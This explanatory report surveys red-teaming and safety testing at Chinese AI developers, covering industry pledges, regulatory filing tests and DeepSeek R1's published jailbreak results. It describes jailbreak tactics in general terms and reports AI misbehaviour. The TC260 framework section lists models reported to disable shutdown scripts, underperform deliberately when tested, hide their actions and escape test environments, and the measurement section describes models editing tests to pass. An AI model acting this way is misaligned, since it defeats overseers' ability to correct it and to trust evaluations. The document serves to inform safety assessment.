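# Red-teaming and alignment research at Chinese AI developers: what is publicly known

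## Red-teaming, alignment and the Chinese developers

Red-teaming and alignment research are both part of making an AI model safe to use. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model, by hand or with software, to find harmful or unintended behaviour. Alignment research develops methods for making a model act as its developers and users intend, and for checking that it does. China's leading AI companies, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, build large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to write, program and carry out tasks on a computer) that people download and use worldwide. These companies say they do both red-teaming and alignment research, but they have published little about how they test their models.

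The "red" in "red-teaming" comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). The US National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, with teams that played the attacker against classified systems. The paper's working definition of AI red-teaming is structured testing for flaws, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation, but it notes that the field has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for the practice. A company can therefore use the term for weeks of attacks by specialists or for an automated run through a list of questions.

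Red-teaming looks for harmful behavior in a model, and alignment work aims to correct it. Suppose a tester tells a model that they are writing a thriller and need to know which household cleaners give off poisonous gas together, and the model explains how to make the gas in a closed room. The red team reports that prompt and answer. For alignment, the developer then collects many variants of the request, asks people to rank possible answers to each, and trains the model further on the rankings until it declines and warns about the fumes instead. The red team then attacks again with old and new prompts. It should also ask some ordinary questions about cleaning, in case the model now refuses those too.

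Ziems, Zhao and colleagues write in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) that the people who rank a model's answers supply the "human preferences" that steer alignment training, though the client or project manager often decides which values count. Red-teaming also needs a second round of attacks to test the fixes. Majumdar and his co-authors call it "performative" if nobody tracks the findings, fixes the serious ones and checks that the fixes cause no new problems.

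### How testers measure safety

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. Testers usually measure a model's resistance to jailbreaks by the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that draw a harmful answer or action. If 5 out of 50 attempts succeed, the rate is 10%.

With so few attempts, the figure is rough. A standard 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 50 runs from about 4% to 21%, and even 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. How successes are counted can matter more than the sample size. If each try against a model has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65%. One tester could truthfully report 10% for this model (per try) and another 65% (per prompt, with ten tries allowed). Published rates are comparable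 only where the attacks, the number of tries and the standard for "harmful" are the same.

Attack success rates measure how easily a model's refusals can be overcome. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model could give serious help with a cyber, biological or similar attack, or escape human control, if it did not refuse. Moonshot published a small evaluation of this kind in October 2026 with its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had removed cyber-related data from the training material, and it then tested how well the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. The benchmark is Moonshot's own, so it is hard for outsiders to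 judge how dangerous a score of 81% is.

Two problems can make either sort of test misleading. The first is evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested, perhaps because the scenario contains an implausibly convenient file of passwords. If the model behaves better when it notices, the test makes it look safer than it is. The second is reward hacking, where a model scores well on a task in a way its designers did not intend, such as by editing the tests for a broken program instead of fixing the program.

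### What developers publish, and why open weights matter

Developers report their results mainly in system cards, which are documents released with a model that describe its safety tests and their results. A safety framework is a standing policy, published in advance, that specifies which safeguards apply at each level of risk. For instance, a company might commit to not releasing a model that can break into a well-defended network without help. Some developers also allow pre-deployment external testing, in which an outside body examines the model before release.

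Many Chinese models are open-weight, which means that the developer publishes the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone can then download the model, run it, study it and modify it, as the glossary beside Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) explains. A user who holds the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing requests, and the developer can no longer monitor use or update the safeguards. A low attack success rate is therefore less reassuring for an open-weight model than for one that stays on the company's servers, and dangerous-capability evaluations matter more. Open weights also have advantages for safety. They let outside researchers test a model without permission, and Moonshot argues that they help more organisations find and fix flaws in their own software.

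### The main developers

Seven companies account for most of the evidence. This is how they stood in early December 2026:

- DeepSeek is a private company in Hangzhou, run by Liang Wenfeng. In April it was seeking its first outside funding, as Qu reported in *China's DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model*. Its V4 Pro and V4 Flash models are open-weight, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek unveils new, low-cost V4 AI models*. A newer model, V4.1-Flash, followed in September; China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) covered it without mentioning the weights.
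- Alibaba, the listed e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models, the most downloaded open-weight family in the world according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. It has nevertheless kept the weights of its current flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed. A smaller Qwen4 model came out with open weights on 4 December, as Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips* noted.
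- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, trades in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology (Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, covered one of its rallies). Its flagship is GLM-5.4, from November. Z.ai has promised the weights but given no date.
- Moonshot AI, in Beijing, is privately funded at a valuation of about $50 billion and may list in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro have been public since early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported.
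- ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, has a research team called Seed that reports directly to its chief executive and its founder, according to 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動：陸本土AI晶片將為大規模訓練提供支撐*. ByteDance offers Seed 2.1, from June, through its own products and a paid interface, as 杨 reported in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* (2026). It published the weights of an earlier model, Seed-OSS, in 2025.
- MiniMax, in Shanghai, has had a Hong Kong listing since the start of 2026. It launched M4 on 3 December and hopes to publish the weights within a few weeks, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026).
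- Tencent, the listed owner of WeChat, announced its model Hy4 on 4 November. Tencent (2026) promised weights and system cards "in the coming days", and the weights appeared on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

Developers of several of these models offered paid access first and released the weights some weeks later, or have yet to release them. A developer can run safety checks before either step, so "tested before release" can mean tested before paid access or before the release of the weights.

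### One word for safety and security

The Chinese term for safety is also ambiguous, because the same word, *anquan* (安全), means both "safety" and "security". Food safety is *shipin anquan*, cybersecurity is *wangluo anquan* and national security is *guojia anquan*. A company that reports *anquan* testing may have checked whether its model gives users dangerous advice, whether hackers can take the model over, or whether it produces political speech that the state forbids.

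In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the English version translated as "safety and security". China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, disagrees with Western readers who took this wording as a sign that Chinese and Western developers worry about the same things. It bases its case on standards that China's internet regulator issued a few months later. Under these standards, red-teaming involves a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which the developer must refresh every month. The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as "undermining national unity". A company must meet the standards before it can file a model for public launch.

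China Media Project also looked at a set of sample questions, written with help from one of the bodies behind the standard, that treats efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a possible threat to national unity. It asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models replied with stock text about the government's good work and named no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some, along with government-sponsored ones. By the logic of the sample questions, the stock replies are the safe ones, even though they did not give the user what they asked for.

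Asking three chatbots one question doesn't establish what the companies themselves mean by *anquan*. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whose view China Media Project was answering, argues that Chinese policy documents have begun to use the word to include the catastrophic risks that concern researchers abroad. Both readings could be right. The list of 31 risks has political items at the top and others that match international standards, and China Media Project accepts that companies have their own internal benchmarks, which vary. Readers can therefore learn very little from a Chinese company's statement that it did "safety testing" unless the company names the hazards.

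### Six questions about a testing programme

The hazards are one of six things a reader needs to know about a testing programme.

1. Which hazards did the testers look for? Moonshot's published comparison concerns hacking. Alibaba removed data that would build attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training and added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Neither step bears on whether a model deceives its users.

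2. Which models did they test? The running release list that DeepSeek (2025) keeps beside its V3.2 announcement has four model releases between 13 August and 17 October 2026. A result for the first of them may not hold for the fourth.

3. At what stage? MiniMax plans internal and outside safety reviews of M4 before it publishes the weights. Customers could already use the model through the company's paid interface on launch, so these reviews guard the second step only. MiniMax had also examined M4's hacking ability during development.

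4. Who did the testing? It could be the company's own staff, a contractor, a state-backed laboratory or an independent group, and they differ in what they have to lose from a bad result. Mediasat's account of the M4 reviews mentions a third party but gives no name.

5. What result did the developer publish? A score with a comparison, such as Moonshot's 81.0% against 90.5%, gives other people something to check and argue with. A sentence in a launch post does not.

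6. What effect did the testing have on the release? MiniMax weakened some of M4's hacking skills in the public version and will offer a separate edition to security research institutions that meet its requirements. Z.ai is holding back the weights of GLM-5.4 until it has finished "necessary safety hardening", in the company's words, which Willison quotes in *GLM-5.4* (2026). Delays of this kind are hard to interpret, because they also make money. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* treats safety as Z.ai's official argument for a move that leaves customers paying for access in the meantime.

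### Testing done, asserted and disclosed

The fifth question needs particular care because it is easy to confuse what a company says with what it did. "Testing done" is any testing that took place inside the company, whether or not outsiders hear of it. "Testing asserted" is testing the company says it did. "Testing disclosed" is testing whose results outsiders can read.

GLM-5.4 is an example of assertion. Xataka reported that Z.ai would not open the model's API until a safety evaluation was complete. The API opened on 2 December, which suggests that Z.ai had finished the evaluation and was satisfied with it. But IT之家's launch notice, *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致*, lists prices and features and includes neither safety results nor the hazards Z.ai examined. Moonshot, by contrast, disclosed hacking scores for K3.1 Pro, though nobody outside the company had verified them when it announced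 the model.

Companies may also test without telling the public. The regulator's standards require them to run question banks before a public launch in China, so every legal chatbot there has probably undergone some testing, even if its maker publishes nothing about it. A missing system card is therefore poor evidence that a company did no testing, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the testing. A general promise that "all models undergo rigorous evaluation" helps them little. They need a model-specific disclosure, meaning a published safety result that they can match to one named model. Chinese developers provide these for only some of their releases.

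## Pledges and government rules on testing

Chinese AI developers' pledges and the government's rules on testing are public, and both include red-teaming. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies pledged to conduct it. *_China_Chatbot_26*, by China Media Project researcher Colville, explains that the state standard for generative AI contains a narrow form of red-teaming under the name "generated content test question bank" (生成内容测试题库). Colville describes this form as asking a model unsafe questions in several phrasings to check whether it gives a harmful answer.

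Red-teaming is therefore a recognised practice in China, in that companies have publicly promised it and must do some of it before a public launch. These promises and requirements are little evidence of how hard companies try. A determined human attacker would follow up on a half-answer, change tactics and give the model a computer to misuse, which testers can't do with a fixed list of questions.

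### What 17 companies promised in 2024

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, announced the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺) in December 2024. The AI Industry Alliance, a consortium that the ministry guides, led the effort. The signatories include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu (now Z.ai), Huawei, Baidu and a subsidiary of ByteDance.

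Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, translate the main promises on testing. The companies promise to assess models' safety before making them public, to keep testing throughout a model's life with "security assessments, red teaming, and alignment checks", and to set up a process for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The China AI Industry Alliance (2024) text also calls for teams that handle safety and risk management. The companies promise to be open about what their models can do and where they fall short.

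The wording leaves each company to choose the hazards, the attackers and the effort.

### How the pledge compares with Seoul

The Chinese text closely resembles the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments presented at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other Western developers signed. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, although the organisers had approached others beforehand. The Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, and the list has grown from 16 companies to 20.

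Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that the Chinese and Seoul commitments make similar promises on red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation, sometimes in identical language. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, infers that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones, and sees a pattern in which Beijing first creates a domestic version of an international idea. In 2023, for example, China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration.

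The documents differ most on what should happen after a bad test result. Seoul signatories must set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain in advance how they will respond if a model reaches one. If they can't bring the risk back below the threshold, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The Chinese commitments cover data and infrastructure protection more fully and include a line on safety measures for open-source projects, but they do not focus on such red lines. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to boost the economy and was still repairing its reputation after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

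This difference affects how a developer should respond to red-team findings. Suppose a red team finds that a new model can guide a novice through an attack on a power company. Under the Seoul text, the developer should already have decided whether that finding blocks the release. Under the Chinese text, the developer should look for such problems and manage them, but could still release the model with a filter and a plan to improve it.

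The Chinese companies that signed the stricter Seoul text have not behaved more strictly as a result. Signatories also promised to publish their safety frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues, citing a December 2025 count by the US evaluation group METR, report that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had not done so. Five other signatories had not either, so the failure is not limited to Chinese companies.

### Later pledges, and who checks them

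CAICT and several partners, including Tsinghua University and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented an expanded version, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It adds international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks, according to Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site. Zhang and colleagues report that it also asks signatories to examine more closely how people could misuse AI in frontier fields. Five companies that had not signed in 2024 signed this version, bringing the total to 22 if all 17 original signatories stayed on.

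On 4 November 2026, 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance's Douyin, made a narrower pledge, a self-discipline pact for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) lists its safety measures as risk assessment, monitoring while the agent runs, control of its behaviour, and a cut-off for when something goes wrong. The pact is aimed at agents that exceed their permissions, leak private data or get out of control, and testing with a set of chat questions would miss most of these problems.

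Verification is the weak point of all these pledges. CAICT said in July 2025 that it would work with the signatories on disclosure and verifying tests. But CAICT also runs the secretariat of the alliance that launched the pledge, so it would be judging companies whose participation it had organised. DeepSeek and other large signatories disclosed that month how they had carried out the 2024 commitments. DeepSeek has reportedly also tested its models for self-replication and skill at cyberattacks, but it did not publish those evaluations.

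The pledges may still matter because voluntary commitments in China can become rules. Singer points out that working groups of the same alliance drafted a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020 that became a basis for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The industry ministry's backing also gives companies a reason to take the pledges seriously even where they carry no penalty.

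### From application to launch

The binding part of the system is filing (备案), the registration that a public generative AI service needs before launch. It is based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued in 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include general chatbots, to pass a security assessment and register. They must show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable.

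TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, turned those broad aims into specifications, first in a February 2024 document known as TC260-003 and then in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The national standard came out in spring 2025 and took effect that November. It is formally only recommended, as the "T" in its name indicates, but companies have to follow it in practice because a model must meet the regulator's standards to be filed.

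Zhang and colleagues describe the standard as having two stages. In the first, the company must assemble documents showing that it trained the model on compliant data, that the data labellers followed the rules, and that it has a sound plan for monitoring the service after launch. Failing this stage is a problem even if the model behaves well.

The model then has to pass tests for the 31 risks on the regulator's list. The tests use the bank of at least 2,000 questions, which must cover every kind of content the service generates and every language it supports. A company that adds image generation or an English version therefore has to write more questions. The company must also keep updating the bank every month after launch.

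After a company tests its own model, the regulator may test it too. Colville reports that, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, the regulator's staff repeatedly question new models about the most sensitive political topics of the day. This makes it harder for a company to pass by training its model on a known list of questions. It also suggests that the regulator worries most about failures on these topics.

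### How a model could pass or fail

The standard sets numerical thresholds for the tests. As an invented example, suppose an assessor draws 1,000 questions at random from the company's bank and accepts the model if at least 900 answers are satisfactory. A model with 895 satisfactory answers would fail, and the company would have to retrain it or add a stricter filter before trying again.

Near the pass mark, the result depends partly on which questions happen to be drawn. A model that would answer 89% of all possible questions satisfactorily should fail but will pass about one time in six, and a model that would answer 91% satisfactorily should pass but will fail about one time in eight.

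More seriously, an overall score can hide a complete failure on one risk. If the 1,000 questions are spread evenly over 31 risks, each risk gets about 32. A model could answer every question on three risks badly and still pass with a score of 903. To prevent this, an assessor needs a separate minimum score for each risk, or at least for the serious ones.

Models also give different answers to the same question. Colville asked DeepSeek's R1-0528 the question about Uyghur exchange programmes five times. It gave the stock reply three times and a full, fairly neutral answer twice, including a recommendation of the World Uyghur Congress, an outspoken critic of the Chinese government. Those two answers would almost certainly fail the regulator's criteria. If the model gives the stock reply 60% of the time, it has a 60% chance of passing when an assessor asks once, but only about an 8% chance of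 giving the stock reply five times in a row. Five attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they show that asking each question once is a weak test.

Colville ran the model through an outside hosting service. Chinese companies add another layer of controls to their own websites and apps, so the same model might do better there. This is a reason for caution about open-weight models, because a company can pass a test with the help of filters that someone who downloads the weights doesn't get.

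### What the questions cover

The 31 risks fall into five groups: content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and the reliability of the service. Much of this would be familiar to a company anywhere, but the political content sets the list apart. In the sample questions that China Media Project examined, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public artwork as a possible form of terrorism and extremism. Negative international opinion of China can count as a national security risk. Another question concerns the democratisation process in Taiwan, which the samples class as undermining national unity. When China Media Project asked Zhipu's GLM-4.5 about this, the model answered that no such process existed.

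The state's list is a minimum, and Chinese researchers and companies add test questions that reflect their own concerns. In a paper from Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Colville found a question about a child who wants to rebut their mother's claim that boys can't wear skirts. A published set from Alibaba and Beijing Jiaotong University includes a question about why Kazakhs need not worry about Japan's release of Fukushima wastewater. That question combines an environmental topic with a Chinese government campaign of the time.

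The required tests largely leave out catastrophic risks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, and they propose adding tests for dangerous capabilities, which the existing assessments lack. A company's question bank may well include a question about bomb-making under terrorism, but it would show only whether the model refuses to answer.

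In its February 2024 document, TC260 told providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI, and mentioned systems that copy themselves, write malware or help to make biological or chemical weapons. This duty is much looser than a requirement to pass a test.

### The case against the system, and the case for it

China Media Project argues, based on the filing rules, that when Chinese companies pledge "safety and security" they mean a Party-led programme that puts political security first. Its best evidence is that ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 commitments had input into the standard. A version had also circulated since February of that year, so the signatories knew what the state meant by red-teaming when they promised to do it.

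This shows that the companies understood the political requirements, but it is weaker evidence that they meant nothing else. A company has good commercial reasons to help draft a standard it will have to meet, whatever its engineers think about safety. The 2025 version of the commitments also added the misuse of frontier systems, which the filing tests hardly cover. The criticism applies most strongly to the filing itself, because a model can do well on this test partly by withholding accurate information.

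The case for the system is that testing is compulsory and happens before launch. A developer can't skip the tests, as it could with a voluntary pledge, and the regulator can keep a failing service off the market. The list also protects users from non-political harms, such as discrimination and unfair commercial practices. The regulator could also add other hazards to its existing procedure, which already has documents, tests and pass marks.

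Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, said in September 2026 that compliance testing needed improvement. Wang named three areas that still lacked regular professional testing: contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of models' guardrails, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The last is close to what most people would expect a red team to test. In the same report, Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described an approach that combines companies' self-assessment with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

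The filing rules also don't cover the release of open weights, because they apply to companies that offer a service to the public in China. This is a large exemption for companies whose main product abroad is downloadable weights. Chinese legal scholars, writing in *Science* with co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek, explained that Chinese regulation exempts research and the open-sourcing of models, and credited this with helping innovation. According to Concordia AI's summary of the article in *AI Safety in China #23*, they also said that misuse of open models could pose "extreme risks", suggested more caution with frontier systems, and urged developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about safety.

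### The governance framework of September 2026

Loss of control gets far more attention in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, a separate, non-binding document. TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, after versions in 2024 and 2025. The CAC guided the work, and research institutes and companies took part, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The framework's wording on loss of control has become more concrete with each version, though the 2024 and 2025 versions both treated it as a future scenario. In the 2024 version, the risk was that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for power. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a new principle of preventing loss of control.

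TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes behaviour already reported in AI models. Some kept running after a shutdown command and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script to continue their task. Some detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done, to get a better verdict. Others exploited flaws in the test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real systems outside. The framework warns that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt AI, as well as the validity of safety tests. It thus includes what researchers call evaluation awareness and reward hacking in an official Chinese list of risks.

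The document also warns of agents that decide on a cyberattack as a step towards a legitimate goal, and of AI that speeds up its own improvement beyond what humans can foresee. It notes that users can strip the safeguards from open-source models and that developers can't repair every copy. It criticises closed models too, because outsiders struggle to audit their safety rules. Its list of inherent safety risks includes foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips and software, which shows how broad the term *anquan* is.

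None of this requires a developer to run a particular test. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the previous version of the framework as non-binding but a possible preview of technical standards and regulations. In an interview on state television, in CCTV's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng said the new version isn't compulsory law but is a yardstick regulators can use to assess a company. The framework proposes grading risks by the setting in which an AI system is used, its level of intelligence (which is close to capability) and the scale of its use. But it has no rule against releasing a model that is found to be able to hack into a bank.

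Binding rules are closer for agents. In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to a news report carried by The Standard. Brian Tse, who heads the safety research group Concordia AI, says it would be the first in the world. The general law has changed less. China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but Concordia AI reads it as a policy signal that creates no new duties for developers.

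### A proposal to add dangerous-capability tests

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, propose using the filing system for catastrophic risks too. They start from China's national emergency plan of February 2025, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and from Chinese law, which divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. They argue that the existing AI rules do too little about prevention, and they compare the missing measures to building codes that prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes.

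Under the proposal, a company would include a safety framework in its filing. The framework would name several levels of dangerous capability beyond what the current model can do and specify the safeguards the company will add when a model reaches each level. The company would also have to run tests for catastrophic risks along with the 31 existing ones, and put the results in a report. The paper suggests the Shanghai AI Laboratory's set of frontier risk tests as an option. Regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds, as California does, or prescribe safeguards for each level of risk.

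The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Chinese template for such a framework in July 2025. It uses two kinds of threshold. A model that approaches a "yellow line" gets stronger protection and closer oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" may face limits on further development or release. In biology, for instance, a red line is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful agents. The template recommends two sets of test questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, to help judge how close a model is to that line. Good answers show that a model has relevant knowledge, but not that a novice could use it to make something dangerous in a laboratory, which takes practical skill and materials.

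Zhang and colleagues want the frameworks to be compulsory because companies can change voluntary ones when they become inconvenient. They cite Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. They concede that their proposal depends on good tests and sensible thresholds, that it works best for dangers people can foresee, and that companies that audit themselves may underreport.

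Attaching the tests to the filing has another limit. The filing covers public services in China, so a company could skip the tests and publish the weights of a model it had never offered there as a service. To cover such models, the new tests would also have to be required before developers release weights.

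## What developers report about their own red-teaming

The fullest known safety report from a Chinese developer covers DeepSeek's R1, a January 2025 model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. DeepSeek published the report in September 2025 as part of a paper in *Nature*. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) called DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its models. R1 is old by now, but its report is still useful for assessing later reports because it covers most of the six questions about hazards, models, stage, testers, results and effects.

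### How DeepSeek tested R1

DeepSeek tested R1 with and without a filter that it calls a risk control system. The company's own service includes the filter, but people who download the weights get the model without it.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the filter's two steps. Software first compares each user message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and eleven safety standards to V3, another DeepSeek model, which judges whether R1's answer breaks any of the standards. The system can then withdraw the answer.

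DeepSeek published the standards in full. They rule out help with weapons, drugs and hacking, encouragement of self-harm, and harmful medical advice. They also forbid the chatbot from promising things it can't do, such as phoning someone. Some are closer to the state's idea of *anquan*. These require answers to comply with "local policies" and forbid the chatbot from teaching people how to get around network restrictions or predicting a stock market crash within the next six months.

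V3 reviews only conversations that contain a word from its keyword list, so it may miss harmful requests that use none of those words.

DeepSeek first used six public sets of test questions, on subjects such as scams, child abuse, suicide, prejudice and privacy. One of them, XSTest, also checks whether a model refuses harmless questions. R1's average safety score was 85.9% without the filter and 95.0% with it, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (94.6%) and OpenAI's o1 (93.6%).

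That entire drop comes from one benchmark, HarmBench, where R1 scored 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without it. DeepSeek attributes the low score to questions about intellectual property. For example, R1 would write out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" on request, which counts as unsafe. Song lyrics seem unlikely to explain a 65% failure rate, since copyright is only one of the four areas HarmBench covers, and DeepSeek did not publish a score for each area. The unfiltered score rose to 58.0% when DeepSeek hid R1's reasoning, so R1 must often have written something harmful in its reasoning before giving an acceptable answer.

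### R1 under attack

DeepSeek also wrote its own test. It defined 28 categories of harm in four groups: discrimination, crime, harm to people, and ethics. It wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each category and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. Because each category has the same number of questions, the ethics of marriage counts as much towards the overall result as cybercrime.

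GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. To count as safe, an answer had to address the question and point out the risks. GPT-4o's grades matched human graders' in more than 95% of a sample. DeepSeek then repeated the test with jailbreaks, randomly combining the questions with 2,232 ready-made instructions meant to trick a model into answering.

These are the results, in per cent. Safe answers make up the remainder.

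| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Refused, plain questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Refused, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
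| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |

Unfiltered R1 gave unsafe answers to 86% of the jailbreak prompts, the worst result in the table. V3 was second worst, at 36%. The two models share a base model, so R1's weakness probably arose in its later training, but DeepSeek doesn't explain how.

The filter turned the worst result into one of the best, almost entirely through refusals. With the filter on, R1 gave safe answers to only about 8% of the jailbreak prompts. Refusing is a reasonable response to an attack, but the filter also lowered the share of safe answers to plain questions, from 69% to 64%. It must therefore have blocked some acceptable answers along with the unsafe ones. Claude gave safe answers to 86% of the same plain questions.

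DeepSeek writes in its summary of the results that R1 does "exceptionally well" on illegal behaviour and ethics. With the filter, those are its two best groups. Without it, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of the questions on illegal behaviour, more than any other model in the comparison. Someone who read only the summary would get the wrong idea about the downloadable weights, which come without the filter.

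The filtered jailbreak rate of 4.3% probably understates how often a real attacker would succeed. DeepSeek added the jailbreak text to existing questions, so the words that triggered the keyword list were presumably still there. A real attacker could reword the question to avoid them, and could also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 4.3% chance of success, 16 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success.

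China Media Project reports in Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* that simple jailbreaks got R1 to give accurate instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and napalm. It calls its results on DeepSeek's own website, where the filter was presumably running, "hardly encouraging". These tests don't give a success rate to compare with DeepSeek's 4.3%, but they suggest that the published attacks were easier to stop than some simple jailbreaks in circulation.

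According to the same article, R1's jailbreak rate was up to three times as high as those of equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. That is about right for Qwen2.5, Claude and GPT-4o, but R1's rate was seven times that of o1. The comparison is uneven because DeepSeek measured R1 without filters, but measured other companies' models together with any filters their makers had added.

DeepSeek concludes that open-source models have a more serious jailbreak problem than closed ones, since people who run them locally have no risk control system. Its figures don't clearly support this. Qwen2.5, which is also open, had an unsafe rate of 29.7%, slightly below GPT-4o's 30.4%. The paper doesn't make clear whether Alibaba's filter was active when DeepSeek tested Qwen2.5. If no filter was active, then R1's problem was specific to R1, but if Alibaba's was, the figure shows little about open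 models either way.

### Fifty languages

DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 languages to make a set of 9,330 questions. It translated all of the questions into the common languages and a portion of them into the rest. This is a sensible test because safety training in Chinese and English may not carry over to other languages.

R1 scored 85.9% across all the languages with the filter and 74.2% without it. Claude scored 88.3% and GPT-4o 75.2%. A refusal earned four points out of five, so a model that refused every question would have scored 80%, more than R1 without the filter. The filter could therefore raise the total by blocking more.

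DeepSeek treated a score below 60% in any language as a sign of high risk. Unfiltered R1 did not score below 60% in any language, while GPT-4o did in two. R1's weakness to jailbreaks therefore doesn't seem to be part of a general drop in safety outside Chinese and English. However, DeepSeek did not report a jailbreak test in the other languages, and the risks from jailbreaks and from using those languages could easily combine.

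### What the R1 tests could not affect

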